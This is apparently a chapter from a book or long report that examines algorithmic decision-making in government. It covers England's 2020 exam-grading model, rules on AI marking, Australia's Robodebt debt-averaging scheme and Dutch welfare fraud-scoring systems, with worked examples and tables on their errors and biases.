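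Appeals could not have contained the problem. When a pupil disputes an ordinary exam result, an examiner can look at her paper again, but in 2020 there were no papers to review. Pupils could not challenge their teacher's ranking and had to rely on their school to appeal. A school could point to wrong data, or argue that its past results were a misleading guide to that year's pupils. If someone like Leah objected to the formula itself, the exam board might well find that it had applied the formula correctly.

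The exam boards also had too little time to handle so many potential appeals. If a tenth of the lowered grades had led to an appeal, the boards would have faced about 28,000, while universities were filling their places within days. Mock exams offered no quick solution, since some schools had not held them and others marked them harshly to make pupils work. Ofqual published criteria for mock-exam appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. After the reversal, it also withdrew the grading and appeals guidance in its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), which it had updated on 11 August. Pupils could still sit an exam that autumn, but by then most university courses would have started.

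### Whether teachers' grades were fairer

Defenders of the model argue that it was fairer on average than the grades that replaced it, and they have a good case on comparability. Once pupils could keep the higher grade, about 38 percent of A-level grades in England were at A or above, up from 25 percent the year before. Schools that had kept their grades realistic by using past results had disadvantaged their own pupils. The model would have removed most of the difference between strict and generous schools, at least in larger classes.

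The 2021 results strengthened this case. The government had cancelled exams again and relied on teachers' assessments, with checks by the exam boards but no statistical model. The share of grades at A or above rose to about 44 percent. It reached about 70 percent at private schools and 39 percent at comprehensives, a gap of 31 percentage points, up from 24 in 2019 and 27 under the model. Some of the widening may have reflected real differences in learning, because private schools often kept up more teaching during the closures. Exams returned in 2022, and by 2023 the share of top grades was close to its 2019 level.

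The defence is weaker on whether individual pupils got accurate grades. Ofqual never tested the model with teachers' rankings, so there is no direct evidence of how many pupils it graded more accurately than their teachers did. Even with perfect rankings, the model gave about four in ten mathematics pupils in the 2019 test a different grade from the one they had earned. Pupils who do badly in an exam have at least had the chance to do well, which Leah did not.

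*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias named after the protesters' chant, accepts that a model could reasonably correct teachers' grades based on how earlier grades from the same school had compared with exam results. If a school's predictions had usually been half a grade too high, for example, the model could take off half a grade. The paper objects instead to forcing individual grades to follow the detailed pattern of the school's past results.

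Such a correction would have left more room for an exceptional pupil or an unusually good class, but it would have needed a reliable record of how generously each school had graded in the past. Ofqual argued that nobody could properly test methods that relied more on the 2020 grades, because there were no equivalent teachers' grades from earlier years. This is a serious practical objection, but it does not make the chosen method fair to Leah. Taylor told MPs that September that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the method.

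The reversal also caused problems. Universities make more offers than they have places because they expect some applicants to miss their grades. In August 2020 many more applicants met their offers than universities had planned for, and some of them had already lost their place to someone else. The admissions service UCAS estimated that about 15,000 pupils rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades to get in. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but some students had to wait a year for a place.

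### What remained after the model had gone

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), by Upol Ehsan and co-authors, examines what happened in Bangladesh after the reversal. Pupils in more than 160 countries take British A-levels, and exam boards had also used statistical standardisation abroad. From 47 interviews and more than a year of contact with pupils, teachers and parents, the researchers concluded that removing the algorithm had not undone its effects. They use the term *algorithmic imprint* for the changes to institutions, working practices and people's lives that persist after an algorithm is removed.

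Ofqual's standardisation model also influenced the teachers' grades that replaced its results. Teachers had produced these grades for Ofqual to standardise, and Ofqual had told schools in May how many years of past results it would use. Some schools used those results to decide how many of each grade to submit. When the government dropped the model, pupils at these schools kept grades that teachers had already lowered in anticipation of it, while pupils at schools that had left the correction to Ofqual kept uncorrected grades.

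England's exam boards did more to undo the damage than most institutions do. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned algorithms, found that owners usually did not reconsider decisions already made using the algorithms. The exam boards reissued every grade. The schools' grades were already on file, so the government had an unusually quick fallback. University places that had gone to other students were harder to restore.

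### What AI may mark now

The 2020 model never marked any work. Newer systems can read an essay and mark it, but England does not allow them to do so alone. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper from January, confirms that using AI as the sole means of deciding a pupil's mark breaks Ofqual's rules, a position the regulator first set out in 2024. This is partly because only a human can count as an assessor under those rules, as *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, explains.

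The rule still allows some use of AI in exams. Ofqual (2024) noted that exam boards already use advanced statistical modelling to support human decisions. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, was broadly positive about using AI to cut costs and improve efficiency when he spoke to MPs, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). But he said pupils should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker, since the present system offers a second human review.

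Companies and others in the assessment industry want to go further. The e-Assessment Association argues that exams have never depended on one person's judgement, and that tired or inconsistent examiners make mistakes. It describes a system that passes an answer to a human whenever the software's confidence is low. This would catch some of the software's errors, but not those it makes with high confidence. A ban on AI as the *sole* marker, like the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions, also still allows an examiner to approve nearly every suggested mark.

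Texas lets software mark most written answers in its state school tests. The state redesigned the tests in 2023 to include many more of these answers, and in spring 2024 it introduced an automated scoring engine statewide to avoid hiring thousands of extra temporary markers. Developers train the engine on about 3,000 human-marked answers. People re-mark about a quarter of the new answers it scores, including those where its confidence is low or the language is unusual. The state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

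Families and school districts in Texas can ask for a person to re-mark an answer for $50, which the state waives if the score goes up. Dallas's school district requested this for several thousand tests, and more than 40 percent of the scores rose. The district had picked tests whose scores looked suspicious, so the engine's overall error rate is probably much lower. Unlike Leah, these pupils had written answers that a person could re-mark.

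## Australia's Robodebt: an unlawful calculation that ran for years

Australia's government ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid social security benefits, for more than four years, whereas England's government dropped its grading model after four days. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used the scheme to unlawfully claim at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Dollar amounts here and below are Australian. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that its central calculation might not comply with the law.

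### What staff used to check

People on many Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight shrinks once those earnings pass a threshold. The Department of Human Services ran the payments through its Centrelink service. From 2004 it compared people's reports with the pay figures employers sent to the tax office.

A mismatch between the two does not prove an overpayment, since a person may have earned the money in months when she claimed nothing. The comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Staff picked the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. For each, a compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If the person could not explain the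 difference, the officer could use legal powers to get pay records from the employer. In 2009–10, about a quarter of mismatches turned out to involve no overpayment, according to *Data matching* (Parliament of Australia, 2017), a chapter from a Senate inquiry.

Checking the other 280,000 mismatches a year this way would have cost too much. From 2010–11 the department kept them on file, and officials came to see them as a large stock of uncollected debt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme doubted this, because officers had already pursued the most promising cases and probably found most of the money. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog post, reproduces much of the Commission's overview.

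Under the new scheme, a computer sent each person a letter about the mismatch that directed them to a website to confirm or correct the figures. No officer read the file first, and the department stopped asking employers for records. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases officers had previously checked in a year.

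The government expected a package of welfare measures in its May 2015 budget to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new scheme. Officials planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three tax years.

### How averaging created debts

If a person did not respond, or accepted the tax office's figure, the system used *income averaging*. It divided their pay equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole tax year.

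Suppose Mia earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. Her job then ends, and she claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight. The first $100 earned in a fortnight has no effect, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. Mia is entitled to the full $500 each fortnight and owes nothing.

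The system divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. With that income, her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

It therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands $5,850. A 10 percent "recovery fee", which the department at first added automatically if a person did not respond, brings the total to $6,435.

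If Jack earns the same wages in the same months but claims the benefit while he is working and reports no earnings, he really has been overpaid.

| | Mia | Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Actual overpayment | $0 | $6,500 |
| Debt calculated by averaging, before the fee | $5,850 | $5,850 |

Averaging income discards information about when people earned it, so it is reliable only for people with steady earnings. People who move on and off benefits often have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

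The Ombudsman investigated a real case much like Mia's. A woman he calls Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit. Her employer's tax record showed her working there all year, and in 2016 the system calculated a debt of $5,874.53. She sent bank statements and an employment contract, but the business had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips. Staff told her it was her responsibility to contact the employer. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

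### The demand for proof

The department previously had to establish that a debt existed, but Robodebt required people to disprove it. This sometimes meant finding payslips from five or more years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. The department could still demand records from employers but chose not to.

Even people who responded promptly could receive a false debt. The letter asked them to "confirm" their income, and many did so because the annual total was correct. Nobody had warned them that the system would average it. A casual security guard, Mr S in the Ombudsman's report, confirmed his total and received a debt of $3,777.43. One of his former employers had gone out of business. The department reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and supplied more details.

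Other people never saw the letter because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people had contacted the department, so it could have expected to average the income of most of the rest. By late January 2017 it had used averaging for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those with debts from the online system. Some people first heard of their debt from a collection agency. The department could also deduct money from current benefits or seize a tax refund.

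The Royal Commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. The Commission found that the scheme had caused despair and lasting harm to families, as quoted in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a Department of Social Services transcript from the day of the Commission's report.

### Legal advice and the Ombudsman

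A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. When Human Services suggested the scheme in 2014, Social Services asked its in-house lawyers about it. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, dates the advice to November 2014.

In February 2015, officials told ministers in a written briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop it further. By 3 March, they had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, said no legislation was needed and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme that month. To legalise averaging, Parliament would have had to change the terms of benefits people had received years earlier.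 The Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition.

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the Ombudsman was investigating. Social Services obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case in support. Officials gave this opinion to the Ombudsman. When he pressed for earlier advice, they also gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns.

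In his report that April, Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for vulnerable people. But he did not question whether averaging was lawful, and he found the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. This was a weak test of accuracy, because the department had stopped collecting the information that could have shown a debt to be false. Glenn also found that officials had never modelled how many debts averaging would overstate or understate.

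Ministers then cited the Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier report as proof that the scheme was sound, including to rebut a Senate committee's adverse findings. The committee was particularly concerned that claimants had to find old pay records without the department's legal powers. In April, a follow-up report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on his office's recommendations. The letters and website had improved, but averaging remained in place.

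### Why individual losses changed nothing

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions. Its members repeatedly ruled that an average could not, on its own, prove a debt.

The department obeyed each ruling only in the case concerned, typically by looking for other evidence of that person's income, and kept averaging everyone else's. The law required the government to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, and under the two departments' own arrangements, Human Services should have referred these cases to Social Services to consider an appeal. But losing a case affected only one debt, while an appeal could have produced an authoritative ruling against the whole method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily find out that someone with the same problem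 had won.

Few people got that far. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people had to work it out before they could challenge it. Many who complained got a reassessment instead, which Glenn thought might explain why the department had recorded so few complaints. A reassessment solved the problem for someone like Mr S, but it also left one fewer person with a strong case who might have challenged the method.

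In 2018 one tribunal ruling did reach the Department of Social Services. The member who decided it had relied on an article in which Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, argued that averaging had no legal basis. The department asked Clayton Utz, a private law firm, for advice. In a draft that August, the firm's lawyers wrote that the law did not allow the government to calculate a person's entitlement by averaging income. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

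### The Federal Court cases

A Federal Court ruling would have been much harder to limit to one claimant. In 2019 two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, asked the court to review their debts. Government lawyers advised that March that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser.

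In September he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over exactly the period her employer had reported. The government then settled with Amato and accepted a court declaration that such data could not establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final, the minister announced that the department would no longer claim debts based on averaging alone. Lawyers filed a class action on behalf of claimants the same day.

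At first the government did not offer a general refund. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose on a central claim in the class action, that it had unjustly enriched itself. On 29 May the government announced that it would repay money collected on debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts.

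Robodebt also lost money. The Royal Commission put the cost of building, running and winding back the scheme at $971 million and the savings at $406 million, a net loss of $565 million before any later compensation.

### Who knew what

The Royal Commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became part of a government programme, but not to find the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept its lack of legal foundation hidden.

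The Commission criticised ministers as well as officials. It found that Morrison knew the scheme used averaging and had just read that it needed legislation, but allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why that advice had disappeared. It also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister during the 2017 controversy, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and that Stuart Robert, a later minister, defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right.

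Holmes also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate, as Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* recounts. The commission opened an investigation in April 2025, and in March 2026 its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services.

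Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. Key admissions they made to investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial, and the Commission considered the other evidence insufficient. ACOSS (2026), the national council of welfare organisations, called the outcome devastating for victims.

The two inquiries judged Morrison differently. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that, according to the anti-corruption body, he did not realise the advice was misleading because of failings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said this finding cleared him of misleading Cabinet. A minister who was not corrupt may still have failed to ask the questions he should have, but the second inquiry was also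 more lenient than the first on that point.

### Two settlements

The first class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021, provided $112 million in addition to the refunds. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* states that settlement payments were less than $300 for 54 percent of recipients and less than $50 for a quarter.

The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. These supported a more serious claim, *misfeasance in public office*, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement. In September 2025 Attorney-General Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the government would pay a further $475 million in compensation,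 the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People the government took money from can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, as can people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

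### Was the algorithm incidental?

There is a good case that Robodebt, often cited as a warning about automated government, was mainly a failure of law and politics. Its averaging was simple division, unlike the scores learned from data that Dutch welfare agencies used. Before the online system was ready, staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 mismatches. The debts would have been just as unlawful if clerks had calculated all of them. The website also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers, and the averaging continued after they arrived. Only two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal mainly with automated decisions. Far more concern legal advice, Cabinet proposals and the duties of officials.

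This explains why the scheme began and lasted, but it does not fully explain its size. The savings depended on handling hundreds of thousands of cases with little staff time, and no government could have afforded to process that many under the old procedure. Automation also removed the need to speak to an officer. In the manual phase, everyone who responded spoke to one, who could listen to their explanation and enter the right figures. Online, someone like Mr S could accept a correct annual total and end up with a false debt without speaking to anyone.

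New legislation would not have solved the problem either. If Parliament had authorised averaging in 2015, Mia would still have received a demand for $5,850, and she would have had less chance of defeating it in court.

In its two recommendations on automation, the Commission called for a consistent legal framework, a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body to audit such systems. The government has accepted both recommendations, at least in principle. Publication might have exposed the averaging before the first letters went out, but it might not have stopped the scheme. ACOSS explained the flaw to the human services minister in December 2016, and the department kept averaging for almost three more years.

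## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

In Robodebt, a calculation produced the debt. Dutch agencies mostly used algorithms earlier in the process, to choose whom to investigate, and officials then decided whether those people had broken the rules. The Netherlands has since abandoned four such systems: one after a national scandal, one after a court ruling, one after criticism from auditors and one after a pilot of the system.

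### How a fraud score chooses people

An agency can build a fraud score the same way as the hostel's risk score. It trains a model on the files of people it has already investigated, each marked by whether the investigator found a violation, and then uses the model to score current recipients or new applicants. Officials investigate the people who score above a cut-off, or the thousand with the highest scores.

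The old files cover only people whom somebody chose to investigate, which can bias the score. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that has obtained several of these systems, gives an example. Suppose an office finds most of its female suspects through anonymous tips, which are often right, and most of its male suspects by checking everyone in a neighbourhood, which seldom finds anything. The files will show a higher rate of violations among the women investigated, even if men and women break the rules equally often, and the score will then count being a woman as a sign of fraud.

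A second problem arises even with perfect records. Suppose 10,000 people receive a benefit and 3 percent of them break the rules. The score flags 70 percent of rule-breakers and 10 percent of everyone else. The second column shows the results of the same score when 21 percent break the rules.

| | 3% break the rules | 21% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| People breaking the rules | 300 | 2,100 |
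| Correctly flagged | 210 | 1,470 |
| Wrongly flagged | 970 | 790 |
| Share of flags that are false positives | 82% | 35% |

If p is the share of people who break the rules, s the share of them that the score catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

When p is small, the honest group is so large that even a low error rate produces more false flags than there are real cases. The score in the first column is still useful to the agency. Investigators choosing files at random would find a violation in 3 of every 100. With the score, they find one in about 18 of every 100, but about four out of five people they investigate have done nothing wrong.

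In Denmark, one model uses nationality, among other factors, to identify people who have moved abroad without telling the benefits agency. According to an Amnesty International report covered by Fortune (2024), 90 percent of the cases opened because of this model turned out not to involve fraud.

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens next. If an official spends five minutes on the file and closes it, the person may never notice, but in the Dutch childcare system, a flag could stop a family's payments.

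### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96 percent for the poorest. The tax authority has run the scheme since it began in 2005. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, which means many parents have to repay some of the money even when nobody has made a mistake.

From 2011 the government became much stricter about fraud, and in 2013 the tax authority began to use what it called a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked, drawing largely on an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with those they had judged incorrect. It gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors and adjusted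 itself as results came in. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand, but the system did not show them why an application had scored highly. The tax authority suspended payments to the parents it had selected.

One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received a higher score. The government later argued that this did not make nationality a risk factor, because the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. This defence is weak because a Moroccan or Polish parent still scored higher than an otherwise identical Dutch parent.

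Officials also selected applicants for investigation by nationality, without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The tax authority also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters, some based on unsubstantiated reports. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, being on a blacklist raised a parent's score in the childcare system, so an unsubstantiated report could later lead to an investigation.

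The repayment rule turned these investigations into a catastrophe. Suppose Anouk's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 90 percent, or €10,800, and she must pay the other €1,200, but she can show that she paid only €1,100. Under a proportional rule, the tax authority would recognise costs of €11,900, allow her 90 percent of that, or €10,710, and reclaim €90. Instead, it treated an incomplete contribution, or a missing signature on the childcare contract, as grounds to reclaim the full €10,800. Poorer parents had received larger allowances, so they owed more.

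If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. She then lost the right to repay in instalments. For someone like Anouk, the tax authority thus treated the size of the bill as proof of bad intent, even though the rule alone had determined that size. The fraud operation also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave it a reason to keep the bills high.

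Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Many appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the law had never required this approach, so the judges could have rejected it. The court changed its position in October 2019.

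The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on the harsh treatment of 232 families, and the press took up the story in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, although Rutte went on to lead the next one. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused, and by that autumn 42,000 parents had come forward. Some families had lost their homes. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on dual nationality.

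The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) found that the failings were serious and systemic and involved all branches of government. The Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, also thought that the mechanisms of the rule of law had eventually worked. They did so about eight years after the model came into use.

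The model was only partly responsible for the scandal, though people often blame the algorithm for all of it. It was one of several ways the tax authority chose parents to check, and Lighthouse Reports considers the extent of its role unclear. Amnesty International, whose report is about the model, calls it a small but important part of the affair. The repayment rule would still have ruined many parents if the tax authority had picked the same number at random. The model made the chosen parents more likely to be foreign, and it flagged them as suspicious for reasons that neither officials nor the parents could examine.

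### SyRI and the Hague court

While the tax authority was scoring parents, another ministry was combining data from across the government in a system called SyRI, short for System Risk Indication. SyRI received a legal basis in 2014, but the technique was already in use in 2005, when one project compared water consumption with benefit records to find people who were not living where they claimed to.

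Under SyRI, a group of public bodies, such as a city, the tax authority and a benefits agency, could ask the social affairs minister to link their files on a neighbourhood. A risk model awarded points for suspicious patterns, such as several people living at one address but claiming housing benefit for another, and gave more points for rarer patterns. If someone's total passed a cut-off and an analyst agreed the case deserved investigation, the minister sent the participating bodies a *risk report*. The report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

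A coalition of civil rights groups, joined by a trade union and two well-known writers, sued the state in 2018 and won on 5 February 2020. The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), rests on Article 8 of that convention, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if this is necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the purpose of the interference and the intrusion.

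The judges accepted much of the government's case. They agreed that welfare fraud was a serious problem, citing uncontested estimates of between half a billion and one billion euros. They did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked, although the claimants said its projects had produced nothing. They also rejected the claim that the system collected data at random.

The state lost because of secrecy. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn from data. But it refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, on the grounds that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges replied that they could not check the description. Three further problems followed from the same refusal:

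- A person with a risk report had no realistic way to defend herself, because she did not know that the report existed or what it relied on.
- Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, which created a risk that it would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, nobody could tell whether the safeguards were enough.
- Analysts did screen out false positives, but the way they made the final selection was secret too.

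The court also objected to the amount of data. The law listed 17 categories, and the judges found it hard to think of any personal data outside them. Each participating body decided for itself whether its files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

The court held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life even if no investigation followed, but it did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, which the claimants could hardly have shown because the state held the evidence. The court put the burden on the government to make its system checkable, which avoided the problem that had kept individual Robodebt claimants from challenging the method.

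The government's worry about evasion is partly justified, since a person who knows that a bank balance triggers a flag may move the money. But the government could have given the judges more verifiable information, and many indicators, such as past claims, are hard to manipulate. The court struck down the SyRI legislation "in its current form" but did not rule out a more open system, and the government did not appeal.

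### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients each year. The city investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people a year on average. Some had to bring in bank statements. Others received visits from investigators who reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there.

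Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to hand over the training data but sent charts summarising it, and accidentally left the underlying records in the charts' source code. This let the journalists run the model themselves.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. In each tree, the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the recipient was a woman, raised or lowered the score slightly. Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of the recipient's last relationship, and caseworkers' notes on matters such as appearance.

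To isolate the effect of one input, the journalists made two copies of the training data. In one they turned everyone into a man and in the other into a woman, changed nothing else, and compared the scores. They did the same for other inputs, and then for combinations:

| Comparison | How much likelier the first group was to score as high risk |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
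| A migrant mother and a single Dutch man | more than 5 times |

Age had the largest effect of any input, and younger people scored higher. This effect was based on training data that included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

These comparisons cannot show whom the model flagged wrongly, because the city withheld the outcomes of the past investigations. The journalists therefore could not test whether, for example, flagged women had broken the rules less often than flagged men. Higher scores for one group could in principle reflect a real difference in rule-breaking.

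The evidence on overall accuracy is more damaging, because the city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50 percent better than choosing people at random. In the city's random checks, about 21 percent of recipients had broken some rule, including by accident, so probably about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had done so. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly unfair, but the improvement over chance was small for a system that needed 315 facts about each person.

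Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. Outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times but could not remove the bias. The code included a check for whether groups such as women were overrepresented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the check.

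Dutch municipalities also used a cruder tool called the fraud scorecard, which they phased out nationally in 2020. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities kept using another program with identical scoring built in.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair score

Amsterdam had also used the scorecard, and in 2019 it set out to build a better system. Caseworkers decided which new welfare applications to pass to investigators, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that an algorithm called Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

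Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from start to finish. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They used only 15 inputs, including assets and earlier claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. One official would check every flag, and another would make the final decision.

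The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its members persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, and in March 2022 they asked it to drop the experiment. They argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate, but the city went ahead.

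Officials then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model that show why this was difficult:

| | Not Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
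| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was biased against foreigners, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that the city considered the files of about 60 percent of the foreign applicants in this data worth investigating, and 47 percent of the Dutch. When two groups differ like this, an imperfect score generally cannot treat them equally on every measure. The difference in these percentages may partly reflect how investigators judged foreigners in the past.

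The city chose the measure in the second row, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. On that measure, applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30 percent worse off, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as badly off as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before replacing them. The caseworkers made the opposite mistake, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often.

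To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This made facts that tended to go with a non-Western nationality weaker evidence of a problem. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between parents and people without children, a gap the city had not examined.

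### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. The model sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners.

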